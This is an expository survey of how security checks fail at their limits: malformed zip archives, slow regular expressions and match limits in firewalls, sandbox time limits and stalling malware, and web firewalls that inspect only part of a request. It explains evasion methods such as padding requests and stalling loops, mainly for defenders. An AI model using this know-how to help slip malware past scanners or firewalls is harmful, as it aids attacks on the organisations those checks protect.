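Malformed archives can have a similar effect. Gootloader, malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a victim's computer, reappeared in November 2025 after a break. *Planned failure* (Walton, 2026) describes how it arrives in a deliberately malformed zip file made of 500 to 1,000 copies of one archive joined end to end. Specialised tools such as 7-Zip and WinRAR often cannot open the file, so automated analysis fails, but the unzip function built into Windows opens it reliably. One 76 MB example contained a single 287 kB script.

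The copies lie side by side, so a nesting limit does not apply. A scanner fails because it reads the file differently than Windows does, a danger Fifield had pointed out for zip files in general. Walton's employer, the security company Expel, responded with a rule that detects the repeated structure, since ordinary archives do not contain hundreds of copies of the same header. Walton also recommends setting Windows to open script files in Notepad, so a double-click displays the script instead of running it.

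In March 2026, a researcher drew attention to malformed archives by altering a zip file's header so that it falsely described compressed contents as uncompressed. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reported that about 60 of 63 antivirus products missed malware hidden this way. The method is less serious than it first appeared because, as Malwarebytes noted, ordinary unzip programs cannot open such a file either, so the attacker needs a special program on the victim's machine to extract the malware.

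CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, at first believed that the unzip tools in Windows and Linux could open these files. After further tests, it stopped classifying the method as a vulnerability. Cisco confirmed that ClamAV cannot scan the files and said it would consider improving this in future releases. CERT/CC still recommends that antivirus makers consider alerting customers to malformed headers, so that customers at least know the scanner may not have read the contents.

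## Slow regular expressions and match limits

Once a checker has unpacked a file or received a web request, it searches the contents for signs of an attack. Many checkers describe those signs with *regular expressions*, a compact notation for patterns of text. For example, `[0-9]` stands for any digit, `cat|dog` for either word, and `a*` for any number of "a"s, including none. One expression can cover thousands of variants of an attack. But checking certain texts against some expressions takes an extremely long time, so an attacker who can choose the text can exhaust the checker. This attack is called *regular expression denial of service*, or ReDoS.

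### Two ways of matching

The part of a program that searches with regular expressions is called its engine. Engines typically follow one of two methods, according to Bhuiyan and colleagues. Ken Thompson published one of them in 1968. A Thompson engine reads the text once, from left to right, and after each character updates a list of every place in the pattern that it could have reached. The list can't grow longer than the pattern, so the search time grows linearly with the length of the text.

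Henry Spencer's method, from a 1994 library, tries one possibility at a time. Where the pattern allows a choice, the engine picks an option and continues. If the match later fails, it backtracks, returning to the choice and trying the next option. This is fast for most patterns and texts, but the number of combinations to try can grow very quickly.

Bhuiyan and colleagues illustrate this by matching the pattern `a*a*`, which describes two consecutive runs of "a", against a text of *n* letters "a" followed by a "b". The final "b" prevents the whole text from matching, but a backtracking engine reports a failure only after trying the different ways of dividing the "a"s between the two runs, which takes about *n*² steps.

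The pattern `(aa*)*` matches any number of groups of one or more "a"s. At every gap between two letters, the engine can either continue the current group or start a new one, so each extra letter doubles the number of possible groupings, and searching a string of *n* letters takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

| Letters "a" before the "b" | Steps for `a*a*` | Steps for `(aa*)*` |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 1,000 |
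| 20 | 400 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 900 | about 1 billion |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1 million billion |

At a billion steps a second, the exponential pattern takes about one second for 30 letters and 13 days for 50. A Thompson engine needs only a few operations per letter for either pattern. Both patterns match the same strings as `a*`, which is fast under either method, so rewriting them that way would solve the problem. Such redundancy is much harder to spot in a long expression.

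### Two accidental outages

On 20 July 2016, the programming site Stack Overflow went down for 34 minutes. According to the company's own account, quoted at length in ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016), the cause was a regular expression that removed spaces from the start and end of a line. A post contained about 20,000 consecutive spaces followed by other text. The engine read from the first space to the last, found that the line did not end there, and started again from the second space, then the third, and so on. This took 20,000 + 19,999 + … + 1 checks, or about 200 million. The number of checks grew only quadratically with the number of spaces, as with `a*a*`, but there were enough spaces to cause the outage.

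The post was listed on the home page, so the servers repeated the work for every visitor. Stack Overflow's load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, checked their health by requesting the same page. This check had a time limit, and when the page became too slow to meet it, the load balancer took the servers out of service even though they mostly still worked. The whole site went down. The company believed that everything except the home page would otherwise have stayed available, according to the extracts in Funky Penguin's *lazy monitoring breaks stuff*.

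Cloudflare's outage on 2 July 2019 started in a safety check. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other organisations' sites and runs a *web application firewall*, which inspects requests for attacks before they reach a site. Graham-Cumming (2019) recounts in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that an engineer released a new firewall rule at 13:42. The rule was in a test mode and could not block anything, but the firewall still ran it on real traffic. Its regular expression backtracked so much that it used up the processors handling web traffic worldwide. Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic at one point, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. The outage lasted 27 minutes.

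The critical part of the expression amounted to `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything again, then an equals sign, then anything. Graham-Cumming found that a backtracking engine takes 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 to match "x=" followed by 20 more x's. It takes 4,067 steps to establish that 20 x's with no equals sign do not match. This is a problem for a safety check, because most of the text it inspects is harmless and should not match.

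Weeks earlier, Cloudflare engineers had accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use while trying to make the firewall use less processor time. The company's tests checked which requests the rules blocked but not how long the rules took to run. To respond quickly to new attacks, Cloudflare also sent new rules to its whole network within seconds, without the staged release it used for other software.

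Engineers ended the outage by switching Cloudflare's firewall off worldwide at 14:07, and switched it back on at 14:52. For those 45 minutes, customers had to rely on Cloudflare's other protections. Nobody caused this gap on purpose, but an attacker may try to create one by overloading a monitor to slip past it, as Paxson described.

### How much of a threat it is

Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a real denial-of-service attack that used ReDoS. They suggest that attackers still prefer to flood a site with ordinary traffic.

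A review of 35 research papers found that most had studied regular expressions in isolation or inside a library. Only seven simulated an attack on a complete system, and only one of those measured how the attack affected other users. Many papers also assumed that attackers could send very long texts. In one study, it took between 100,000 and a million characters to cause a ten-second delay, whereas two common web servers accept only about 8,000 characters of request headers. The body of a request can be much longer, so this objection applies only to expressions that search headers.

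Other results suggest the danger is real. Staicu and Pradel, whose work the review covers, found that 339 of 2,846 popular sites, or about 12%, were vulnerable. Bhuiyan and colleagues also attacked small test applications built on ten libraries with known ReDoS flaws, sending 100 hostile requests a second for ten seconds. With 5,000-character inputs, a flaw in the semver library cut the server's throughput to less than a tenth of its normal level. That flaw's published severity was only 5.3 out of 10, while a flaw in the charset library, rated 7.5, barely affected the typical response time.

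A third library, celo, accepted email addresses of at most 60 characters, but an input of 25 characters was enough to shut down the server. That limit would make a quadratic search harmless, but it offers little protection when each extra character doubles the work.

The review also examined the engines of nine programming languages and found that most now had some defence:

| Language | Defence | On by default | Rating |
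|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | Thompson's method only | Yes | Safe |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Additional Thompson-style engine | No | Partly safe |
| C# | Time limit, additional linear-time engine | No | Partly safe |
| Ruby | Record of failed attempts, time limit | Yes | Partly safe |
| Java | Record of some earlier results | Yes | Partly safe |
| Perl | Record of some earlier results, step limits | Yes | Partly safe |
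| PHP | Step limits | Yes | Partly safe |
| Python | None | – | Not safe |

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the newer defences on 1,000 expressions that an analysis tool had predicted would be slow. They ran the expressions on old and new versions of the engines, with optional defences switched on. The number of slow searches fell substantially. Searches that took exponential time disappeared in JavaScript and C#, but some remained in Ruby and Java. Developers who leave the optional defences off do not get this benefit.

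Many developers doubt that ReDoS reports deserve their attention. Between 2020 and early 2025, they accepted only about half of the fixes that GitHub's automated update tool proposed for these flaws. Some point out that the vulnerable expression never handles text from strangers, so users could attack only themselves. This objection is fair for many reports, because scanning tools often examine an expression without checking whether an attacker can supply its input.

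In May 2025, the developers of vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once, disclosed slow regular expressions in four of its files. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists their advisory in *CWE-1333 Inefficient Regular Expression Complexity*. One expression searched a model's output for requests to use a tool. Users can influence what a model writes, so an attacker might reach this expression through the model. Another was in a script for measuring performance, which outsiders would normally be unable to reach. The developers rated the problem moderate and fixed it in version 0.9.0.

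CIRCL lists a flaw from April 2026 in @hapi/content, a library that reads the headers of web requests. This flaw was easier to exploit because a single request from anyone on the internet could make a server process stop responding.

### When a search stops at its limit

A cap on matching steps, such as ClamAV's, controls exhaustion, but the program must then handle a third outcome besides "match" and "no match".

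PHP, a language used for many websites, limits how often a search may backtrack and how deeply it may nest. Its matching function returns 1 for a match, 0 for no match, and `false` if an error, such as reaching a limit, stopped the search. An ordinary yes-or-no test treats 0 and `false` alike. Suppose a website uses such a test to block comments that match a pattern for malicious code. The filter fails open, accepting any comment that reaches a limit, so an attacker can get malicious code through by writing a comment that does so.

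The same mistake has the opposite effect if the pattern describes what is allowed, such as a valid postcode. The filter then fails closed, because it rejects any entry whose search didn't finish. Programmers can avoid both errors by testing explicitly for `false` and treating it as a sign that the search didn't finish.

The open-source web application firewall ModSecurity instead sets an internal flag when a search reaches its limit, then carries on. A separate rule is needed to check for the flag and determine the response. CentOS, a version of Linux, supplies a ModSecurity configuration file with a rule that refuses the request. If an administrator removes that rule, the firewall fails open.

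### Why administrators raise the limits

CentOS's file sets ModSecurity's limits on matching steps and on recursion at 1,000 each, and ordinary requests can exceed them. In a support thread called *OWASP REQUEST-942 ModSecurity Issue*, an administrator reported a log full of errors saying "PCRE limits exceeded" (PCRE is ModSecurity's matching engine) soon after upgrading a site's WordPress and online shop software. The errors came from real visitors and the administrator's own visits. They involved a rule in the OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of ModSecurity rules, that is meant to stop database attacks. The server was also under heavy load, which returned to normal only when the administrator switched off the whole rule set.

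One reply suggested exempting the site from the rule. Another recommended raising both limits to 250,000, as the security company Atomicorp advised. FirstWave's *Apache and ModSecurity* (2020) describes similar errors for every page requested, and says the warnings stopped after the same change.

Raising the limits is better for security than removing the rule, because more searches finish. But a limit of 250,000 is 250 times CentOS's setting, so hostile text can make each search do up to 250 times as much work. A firewall may also run many searches on one request. Cisco warns of the same trade-off in *Regular expression limits overrides for intrusion rules*, part of its network monitoring documentation, and advises everyone except experienced rule writers to keep the default limits.

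According to OWASP Core Rule Set's *Regular Expression DoS weaknesses in CRS* (2019), users of ModSecurity 3 could not change the match limits without recompiling the program, which left them no easy workaround for slow expressions.

### The dispute over CVE-2020-15598

A limit on the matching steps in each search does not stop a program from running many short searches. ModSecurity 2 stopped after the first match, but version 3 found every match in the text. OWASP Core Rule Set (2020) gives the example of a rule that blocks any request containing a digit. If the request contains a 15-digit number, version 3 finds and stores all 15 digits, even though the first was enough to block the request.

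The Core Rule Set team demonstrated an attack with a script that sent requests of about 700 kB to an eight-core server. The server stopped responding within seconds but recovered fairly quickly once the attack ended. The team considered 58 of its rules vulnerable, about a third of those in a default installation, and rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10.

Trustwave, which maintained ModSecurity, did not consider this a vulnerability, and explained why in *ModSecurity Regular Expressions and Disputed CVE-2020-15598*, a post now on the site of another security company, LevelBlue. It said that the engine did exactly the work the rules required, that the delay grew in proportion to the text, and that finding every match was useful for rules that collect every occurrence of something. Trustwave accepted that it had not documented the change. It had already decided to restore the old behaviour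 and offer the new one as a separate option, but it saw no reason for an urgent release. In the meantime, administrators could reject very large inputs, and rule writers could change their expressions so that the first match covered the rest of the text.

According to the public record of the flaw, reproduced by Packet Storm, Trustwave also argued that an attacker would need to know that a site used a suitable rule and roughly what its expression looked like. This argument is weak for the Core Rule Set, because anyone can read its rules. Trustwave acknowledged that public rule sets were more likely to be at risk than private ones.

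The Core Rule Set team refused to rewrite up to 60 expressions to suit a change that Trustwave had never announced and had since reversed in its development version. The team also thought the new expressions would be slower and harder to read. It published its findings in September 2020, 91 days after the first report, with a patch for the existing version. Debian and the makers of the NGINX web server adopted the patch.

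By then the two sides agreed on what the software did and that most rules needed only the first match, but not on whether the fix was urgent or who should supply it. The demonstration supports the Core Rule Set team on urgency, since one script could disable a server that used the standard rules. The team had received a similar complaint about its own work a year earlier. Debian's *CVE-2019-11391* describes a report of a slow expression in the Core Rule Set, which the maintainer rejected because nobody could exploit it through ModSecurity.

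### Linear-time engines

With a Thompson engine, no text can make the number of steps explode, so a search needs no step limit and always determines whether the text matches. After its outage, Cloudflare planned to switch to Google's RE2 or Rust's regular expression engine, both of which are Thompson engines. Bhuiyan and colleagues tried RE2 in eight of their ten vulnerable libraries and repeated the attack with 5,000-character inputs. No requests failed, though some still timed out in one library.

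The time still depends on the pattern. An expression that requires exactly 1,000 repetitions may make the engine keep track of about 1,000 places in the pattern, which can take a lot of time or memory. But the rule's author sets the number of repetitions, so an operator can find the most demanding rules before an attacker does.

Thompson engines also lack some features that rule writers use, such as backreferences and lookaround. A backreference requires an earlier piece of the text to appear again, as in a search for any word typed twice in a row. The engine would have to store that word, but its list of places in the pattern doesn't include the matched text. Lookaround checks the neighbouring text without including it in the match. A backtracking engine can support both features fairly easily because it follows one possibility at a time and can record the steps that led to it.

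Ruby's regular expression engine still backtracks, but it records each combination of a place in the pattern and a place in the text that has failed, and does not try it again. A pattern with *m* places and a text of *n* characters have only about *m* × *n* combinations, so for a given pattern the search time grows linearly with the length of the text, though the record takes memory. Davis and colleagues developed the method, and Ruby's developers added it in 2022 with about 1,100 lines of code. It does not cover backreferences or lookaround. For those, Ruby offers a time limit, which again leaves some searches unfinished.

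Switching engines can also weaken a safety check, because the same expression can have different meanings in different engines. Davis and colleagues found that a quarter of the expressions they studied differed in meaning or speed across eight programming languages. A rule whose meaning changes may stop detecting the attack it was written for, so operators have to retest their rules after a switch, and Cloudflare alone had 3,868 rules in 2019.

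## Malware sandboxes and their time limits

Searching a file for known patterns often fails when an attacker has compressed or encrypted a program so that its real code appears only once it runs. Security companies therefore also run suspicious programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer usually simulated in software (a virtual machine), and record what they do. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), for example, uses the open-source sandbox CAPE. CAPE logs a program's activity, and the virtual machine returns to a clean copy before the next program starts. The sandbox stops each program after a fixed time, and other software or a person uses the log to judge whether the program is malicious.

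A sandbox that stops a program after two minutes cannot determine whether the program had finished its work or had yet to start it, whereas a file scanner that reaches its limit can at least calculate how many bytes it has not read.

### What a longer run costs

One machine can run 720 programs a day at two minutes each, or 144 at ten minutes each. The table extends this to 1,000 machines. Its last column uses a 2018 figure from the security company McAfee, which reported receiving more than 600,000 new samples a day, according to *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018).

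| Time per program | Programs a day on 1,000 machines | Machines needed for 600,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2,880,000 | 209 |
| 2 minutes | 720,000 | 834 |
| 4 minutes | 360,000 | 1,667 |
| 10 minutes | 144,000 | 4,167 |
| 1 hour | 24,000 | 25,000 |

A sandbox with too little capacity builds up a queue. *Enter Sandbox* (2014) describes a public service for Android apps that had a backlog of over 300,000 samples, so a new submission would have waited about 400 days.

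The table assumes that every program runs to the limit, but many end sooner. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, found that about 71% of the malware that ran properly ended within two minutes. If those programs last one minute on average, the rest run to the limit, and the sandbox moves on as soon as a program ends, each program takes an average of about 1.3 minutes under a two-minute limit and 3.6 minutes under a ten-minute limit. The longer limit therefore takes nearly three times as long, rather than the five times implied by the table's assumption.

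Researchers have mostly chosen their time limits by intuition. Küchler and colleagues tabulated the limits in 54 papers and found values from 30 seconds to an hour, with two and five minutes the most common. Only a handful of the papers gave a reason, and none supported the choice with an experiment. One paper from 2018 called its five-minute limit "arbitrarily defined".

### Waiting and stalling

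The simplest way for malware to outlast a sandbox is to make a sleep call, which asks the operating system to pause the program. The sandbox can skip the pause by returning from the call immediately and moving its clock forward. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion*, some malware checks for this by comparing the time before and after a pause with the value it expects.

*Stalling code* keeps a malicious program busy during analysis. In *The Power of Procrastination*, Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel (2011) defined it as code that runs much more slowly in the sandbox than on a real computer, even allowing for the sandbox's usual slowdown, and that takes up a considerable part of the time available for the analysis. It is usually a loop that repeats an operation that runs quickly on a real computer but slowly under observation.

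Kolbitsch and colleagues took their example from malware submitted in February 2010 to Anubis, the sandbox they worked on. A loop ran 15 million times, each time calling a trivial system function twice and making no real use of the results. On a real computer the loop took milliseconds. But Anubis made a log entry before and after every call, for a total of 60 million entries. They estimated that this would take about ten hours. That is only 0.6 milliseconds per entry, so no single step was unusually slow.

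Anubis could have stopped recording that function, but other malware used different ones, including the function for writing to files, which a sandbox can hardly ignore. Stalling code can also exploit the slowness of the simulated processor. In the researchers' tests, programs that relied heavily on certain operations ran up to 45 times slower in the sandbox, while ordinary programs ran less than ten times slower on average. A 45-fold slowdown turns a ten-second delay on a victim's computer into seven and a half minutes in the sandbox.

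This difference helps attackers because a long delay on the victim's computer is risky. During the delay, antivirus software or an attentive user may stop the program, or the computer may restart. Stalling code also works without checking where it is running, so making the sandbox look more like a real computer does not help defenders.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Delay Execution* lists a variant called API hammering, in which malware makes huge numbers of system calls. The calls delay the harmful part so that it can run after the sandbox's time limit, and they may also overload the sandbox with junk data.

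### Getting past a stalling loop

Kolbitsch and colleagues built Hasten, an extension to Anubis that tries to get a stalled program moving again within the normal time limit. Hasten has three modes.

In *monitoring mode*, Hasten counts the program's system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or contact a server) and checks every five seconds whether the program is making progress. The program may be stuck if it makes very few successful calls, unusually many calls or many failed calls, or if the mix of calls is unusually repetitive or varied. The researchers set the thresholds so that none of 5,000 malware samples that had already shown obvious activity would raise an alarm.

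If progress is too low, Hasten switches to *passive mode*. It maps the code the program is repeating and reduces logging for that code only, so the loop runs faster. Full logging resumes as soon as the program reaches code it has not run before, so an attacker cannot easily hide malicious code in a part of the loop that has not yet run.

Less logging does not help if the loop is slow because of the simulated processor. For such cases Hasten has an *active mode*, which forces the program out of the loop by reversing the result of the test that would have kept it there.

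Forcing a program out of a loop can leave it with wrong values. If the loop was counting to 15 million, the counter will be far too low, and malware can check it afterwards and quit if the loop was interrupted. Hasten therefore marks every value that the loop was changing. When the program later depends on a marked value, Hasten pauses it, extracts just the instructions that compute the value, and runs them at full speed on a real machine. Hasten had to handle such values in 780 runs.

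The researchers tested Hasten on 29,102 samples submitted to Anubis between August 2010 and February 2011. They left out programs that had ended within the 240-second limit, since Anubis had already observed their full run.

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Tested | 29,102 |
| Showed low progress at some point | 9,826 (33.8%) |
| Had a delaying loop that Hasten could identify | 6,237 |
| New behaviour with reduced logging only | 1,003 of 3,770 |
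| New behaviour after a forced exit | 549 of 2,467 |

Hasten revealed new behaviour in 1,552 programs, about a quarter of those with a delaying loop and 5% of all those tested. Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next, so the researchers ran each program with and without Hasten at the same time, then compared the run without Hasten to an earlier ordinary run. They did not credit Hasten with new behaviour if the two ordinary runs differed more than the runs with and without Hasten. Without that correction, the count rises to 3,275.

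The 33.8% does not measure deliberate stalling, because many of the 3,589 programs without an identifiable loop were mostly asleep or were slow only briefly. Of the 1,552 programs, 543 called one of two functions more than 5,000 times inside a loop for no apparent purpose, which is better evidence of intent.

In 1,320 of the runs with reduced logging, nothing new appeared, typically because the 240-second limit expired before Hasten had mapped the whole loop. Other programs had no further activity to observe because the attackers' servers had gone offline.

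Kolbitsch and colleagues also described how attackers might defeat each mode. A loop that made a normal number and variety of successful system calls would not raise an alarm. They suggested also measuring how much new code a program runs, and sometimes switching to passive mode at random. They considered active mode the most vulnerable. Hasten takes the first exit it meets, which may skip malicious code inside the loop or lead to an error, as happened in 277 runs. Saving the machine's state and trying several exits would help, though each attempt uses more of the available time. Hasten may also miss some values that a loop can change, because it marks only those it detects changing.

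*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for handling malware that quits early instead of stalling. The password stealer StealC, for example, exits if a date written into the program has passed, so a longer time limit would reveal nothing. The system gives a language model the record of the instructions that led to the exit, and the model writes a rule that makes the sandbox skip the check. It got past the checks in 79% of 334 samples, where success meant that the program ran further than before. The experiments took 13,778 sandbox runs, or about 41 per sample, but this total includes comparisons between four language models.

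### How much happens in the first two minutes

Küchler and colleagues wanted to know how much a sandbox misses by stopping early. Between November 2019 and May 2020 they collected about 86,000 malicious programs, each on the day it first appeared on VirusTotal. They added 14,000 harmless programs that had been on VirusTotal for at least six months without any antivirus product flagging them. They ran every program for up to 15 minutes and restarted the clock if the program launched another one that it had written to the disk.

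The researchers measured behaviour by counting *basic blocks*, short stretches of code that always run from start to finish. A program that encrypts a thousand files makes thousands of system calls but repeats the same few blocks, so new blocks are a better sign of new behaviour. Of all the blocks that the programs executed in 15 minutes, 98% had appeared within the first two. Programs that were still running at the end followed nearly the same pattern, with over 90% of their blocks appearing in the first minute. Including shared library code lowers the two-minute figure to 91%.

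The researchers also trained a classifier to tell malicious programs from harmless ones by their system calls, using programs that ran for at least five minutes. Data from after the first minute did not improve its score, which was 0.968 with one minute of data, 0.965 with five and 0.966 with ten, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The 98% figure is a share of the code that ran within 15 minutes, not of all the code in the programs. A single run typically executes only 10 to 40% of a program's code, and the total excludes any code that would have run only after the 15 minutes. The researchers' sandbox also took 1.4 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary one, so its two minutes correspond to roughly 30 to 90 seconds in an ordinary sandbox.

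Sleep calls made little difference overall. About 14% of the malware made at least one, but three quarters of those programs slept for less than a minute in total. Some 3.1% of all the malware slept for more than three minutes, and 2.3% for more than ten. Küchler and colleagues concluded that a company whose sandbox does not skip sleep calls can expect 2 to 3% of samples to evade it completely. For a sandbox that runs 720,000 malicious programs a day, that would be 14,000 to 22,000 a day.

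A sandbox could return a verdict of "unfinished" for any program still running at its time limit, but many programs would be affected. In this study, 28% of the malware and 17% of the harmless programs were still running at two minutes, so blocking every unfinished program would block about one in six harmless ones.

### Measuring limits that companies do not publish

As far as Küchler and colleagues could tell, no security company had disclosed how it set up its automated sandboxes. So they wrote a harmless program that contacted their own server every ten seconds. They submitted it to VirusTotal, which passes files on to many companies, and to a list of online sandboxes. The time between the first and last messages showed how long each sandbox ran the program.

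Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run the program. Of these, 23 ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Another four shortened its pauses, so its messages arrived in a burst, and stopped it after at most two or three minutes. The remaining five ran it several times over the month, but for only two or three minutes each time.

Every limit was therefore four minutes or less, and outsiders had been able to measure the limits even though they were kept secret. Only four of the 32 sandboxes skipped sleep calls, although Küchler and colleagues considered this easy and recommended it for all of them.

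### Servers that malware contacts later

A study ten years earlier seems to contradict the two-minute result. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2011), in *Sandnet*, ran 104,345 samples for about an hour each and recorded their network traffic. Only 23.6% of the addresses the malware contacted appeared in the first five minutes, and only 6.1% of the connections started in that time. Five minutes is 8.3% of an hour, so connections started slightly less often in the first five minutes than later. After the first five minutes, 4.8% of the samples began using a new type of network protocol.

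The results of the two studies are compatible, even though their malware dates from different periods. A program that has joined a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, can use the same code to contact one new address after another. Küchler and colleagues saw this too, with about a tenth of the malware that ran for the full 15 minutes contacting between 10 and 820 addresses. Contacting more addresses adds almost nothing to the count of basic blocks, but the addresses matter to a defender who wants to block the servers behind an attack.

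The right limit therefore depends on the purpose of the run. Two minutes was usually enough to recognise the malware of 2020 as malicious, but an hour was far better for finding the machines it communicated with. Rossow and colleagues needed the equivalent of 12 years of machine time and had only 20 virtual machines, which can handle 480 samples a day at an hour per sample.

### Whether two minutes would still be enough if attackers adapted

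The two-minute result comes from a time when few attackers were trying to outlast sandboxes by sleeping, so it doesn't show what they would do if more sandboxes became good enough to make waiting worthwhile. A program that waited five minutes would have outlasted all 32 sandboxes in the probe, except perhaps those that skipped its pauses. A defender has to pay for more machines to lengthen the limit, while an attacker can respond just by changing a number in the program. Waiting risks discovery on the victim's computer, but stalling code largely avoids that risk.

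The way Küchler and colleagues selected their samples probably also hides some successful evasion. They counted a program as malicious only if at least five antivirus products had flagged it, so the study left out malware that nearly all of the products had missed. They also discarded about a tenth of the malicious samples for doing too little when run. This was reasonable because many such programs are broken, but it could also have removed programs that spent the full 15 minutes in a tight stalling loop.

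Other researchers have since relied on the result. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites it. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) also cited it, in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, when they set their own limit at five minutes, equivalent to about two minutes and twenty seconds without the delay from their measuring tool. Relying on it was reasonable for them because they expected to see the evasion techniques they were looking for within seconds. But if most studies stop at about two minutes, they can't show whether malware has started to wait longer.

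Maffia and colleagues analysed 183,340 programs and found signs that attackers adapt. The share of malware using at least one evasion technique rose from 32% in 2016 to 40% in 2020, and timing tricks became more common. Most of these tricks, however, measure time to detect a sandbox rather than to cause a delay. Stalling was among the ten most common techniques in malware from targeted attacks, at 2.3%, but not in ordinary malware. The difference may be small, because the tenth most common technique in ordinary malware was also at 2.3%. Still, an attacker targeting one organisation can probably wait longer than one trying to infect as many computers as possible.

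The security company Picus ranked sandbox detection and evasion as the fourth most common attack technique in its *Red Report 2026*, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Digital Parasite" Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion*. Fixed Intel, a website that repeats the report's findings, says the technique appeared in 20% of 221,054 samples from 2025, after two years off the list. These figures include malware that checks for signs of a virtual machine or for mouse movements, so the share that depends on time is unknown.

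*What Malware Actually Does*, from November 2026, shows that a single sandbox's results can vary widely between types of malware. CAPE recorded detailed behaviour for 61 of 65 samples of Vidar, the password stealer that attackers had inflated with zeros to avoid scanners. It did so for 91 of 244 samples of AsyncRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, and for none of 200 samples of Phorpiex. A longer run would help only with any remaining samples that were waiting for the run to end. Others may have detected the sandbox, lacked a file they needed or lost contact with their servers.

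Küchler and colleagues advised companies to reset their limits regularly using recent samples, rather than treat two minutes as permanent. To do this, a company needs to run some samples well past its current limit, so that it can see behaviour that appears only after the limit. *MLRan* (2025), which presents a collection of ransomware recordings, recommends varying the running time at random so that malware cannot rely on a fixed limit.

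A sandbox could run a few programs for much longer and still handle most of its usual load. If a company with 1,000 machines ran one program in a hundred, chosen at random, for an hour and the rest for two minutes, it could handle about 558,000 programs a day, compared with 720,000 if every run lasted two minutes. Malware that waited half an hour before acting would escape detection in most runs, but if 300 variants of it reached the sandbox, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them ran for the full hour.

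## Web application firewalls and oversized requests

Even a web application firewall with a fast search engine can miss an attack, because it usually searches only the beginning of a long request. A web request has *headers*, short lines that describe it, and often a *body*, which contains data such as a completed form or a photograph.

### Why firewalls read only the first part

The firewall has to decide whether to block a request before forwarding it to the site's server, so it keeps the body in memory while searching it. If it handles 10,000 requests at once, storing 8 KB of each takes about 80 MB of memory, 128 KB takes 1.3 GB and 1 MB takes 10 GB. Searching more text also makes the visitor wait longer. According to Progress' *WAF* (2023), the company's LoadMaster firewall allows a limit of up to 50 MB, but any limit above the default of 1 MB requires extra memory.

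Sometimes the firewall receives only part of a long request. This happens with AWS WAF, a firewall from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, because the AWS services in front of it don't pass on the rest. AWS gives the example of a request with 205 headers, of which the firewall can inspect only the first 200. If the firewall allows the request, the website still receives all 205.

The table shows how much of a request body AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure inspect, according to their documentation.

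| Service | How much of the body it inspects | What it does with a longer body |
|---|---|---|
| AWS WAF for Application Load Balancer and AppSync | 8 KB | Follows the customer's choice for each rule |
| AWS WAF for CloudFront, API Gateway and several other services | 16 KB by default, up to 64 KB | Follows the customer's choice for each rule |
| Cloudflare, Free plan | 1 MB | Cuts off the text that rules can search and flags the request |
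| Cloudflare, Professional and Business plans | 8 KB by default, up to 1 MB on request | Same |
| Cloudflare, Enterprise plan | 128 KB by default, up to 1 MB on request | Same |
| Azure Application Gateway | 128 KB by default, up to 2 MB with newer rule sets | Blocks the request in prevention mode, ignores the rest in detection mode |

Eight kilobytes is about 1,300 words of plain English, so ordinary visitors' requests often exceed the lowest limits. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) gave the limit for its middle plans as 8 KB. Cloudflare later removed the figure from the notice, and its current documentation states only that these plans have a lower limit than Enterprise.

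Attackers can pad requests to get past these limits, just as they pad malware. Padding a request takes much less data than padding malware, because the limits are in kilobytes instead of tens of megabytes. The providers document this risk, and Microsoft warns that a low inspection limit may let malicious content through uninspected.

Azure's Application Gateway limits both how much of a request body the firewall inspects and how large a body it accepts. Both limits are 128 KB by default, so in prevention mode the firewall blocks any body too large to inspect in full. File uploads have a separate size limit. With newer rule sets, an administrator can change the two limits independently or stop enforcing the size limit. If enforcement is off, the gateway accepts requests of up to 4 GB, but the firewall inspects at most 2 MB of each.

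### AWS's oversize handling

Customers who write a rule in the AWS web console must choose how it handles requests that are too long to inspect in full. AWS calls this *oversize handling* and offers three options. "Continue" applies the rule to the part of the request within the limit. "Match" and "No match" treat the request as matching or not matching the rule, without inspecting it. Rules created outside the console default to "Continue".

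Suppose a writer submits a 24 KB short story through a magazine's website, and the firewall has the default limit of 16 KB. The story is harmless. The result depends on the option and on whether the rule describes what to block or what to allow:

| Option | A rule that blocks database commands | A rule that admits bodies with a valid submission code, on a site that blocks everything else |
|---|---|---|
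| Continue | Searches two thirds of the story, finds nothing and lets it through | Admits the story if the code is in the first 16 KB |
| Match | Blocks the story | Admits the story |
| No match | Lets the story through | Leaves the story blocked |

The table assumes that no other rule intervenes. "Match" fails closed for the first rule, the blocking rule, and open for the second. "No match" does the reverse, much as PHP's unfinished searches have opposite effects in different filters. For the blocking rule, "No match" is worse than "Continue" because the rule would miss even an attack in the first line. "Continue" finds that attack but misses one in the last third of the body, and the rule's result does not show that the search was incomplete.

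AWS recommends adding a rule that blocks all oversized requests and runs before the other rules. Sites that need to accept some long requests can allow those specifically, although AWS notes that the firewall cannot inspect them in full.

AWS's ready-made core rule set includes a rule that blocks large bodies. According to AWS, at least one other rule in the set, which looks for attempts to steal internal server data, uses "Continue". If the magazine switched off the size rule to accept stories, an attacker could get past this other rule on any page of the site by placing the attack beyond the part of the body it inspects. Exempting only the submission page would limit the gap to that page.

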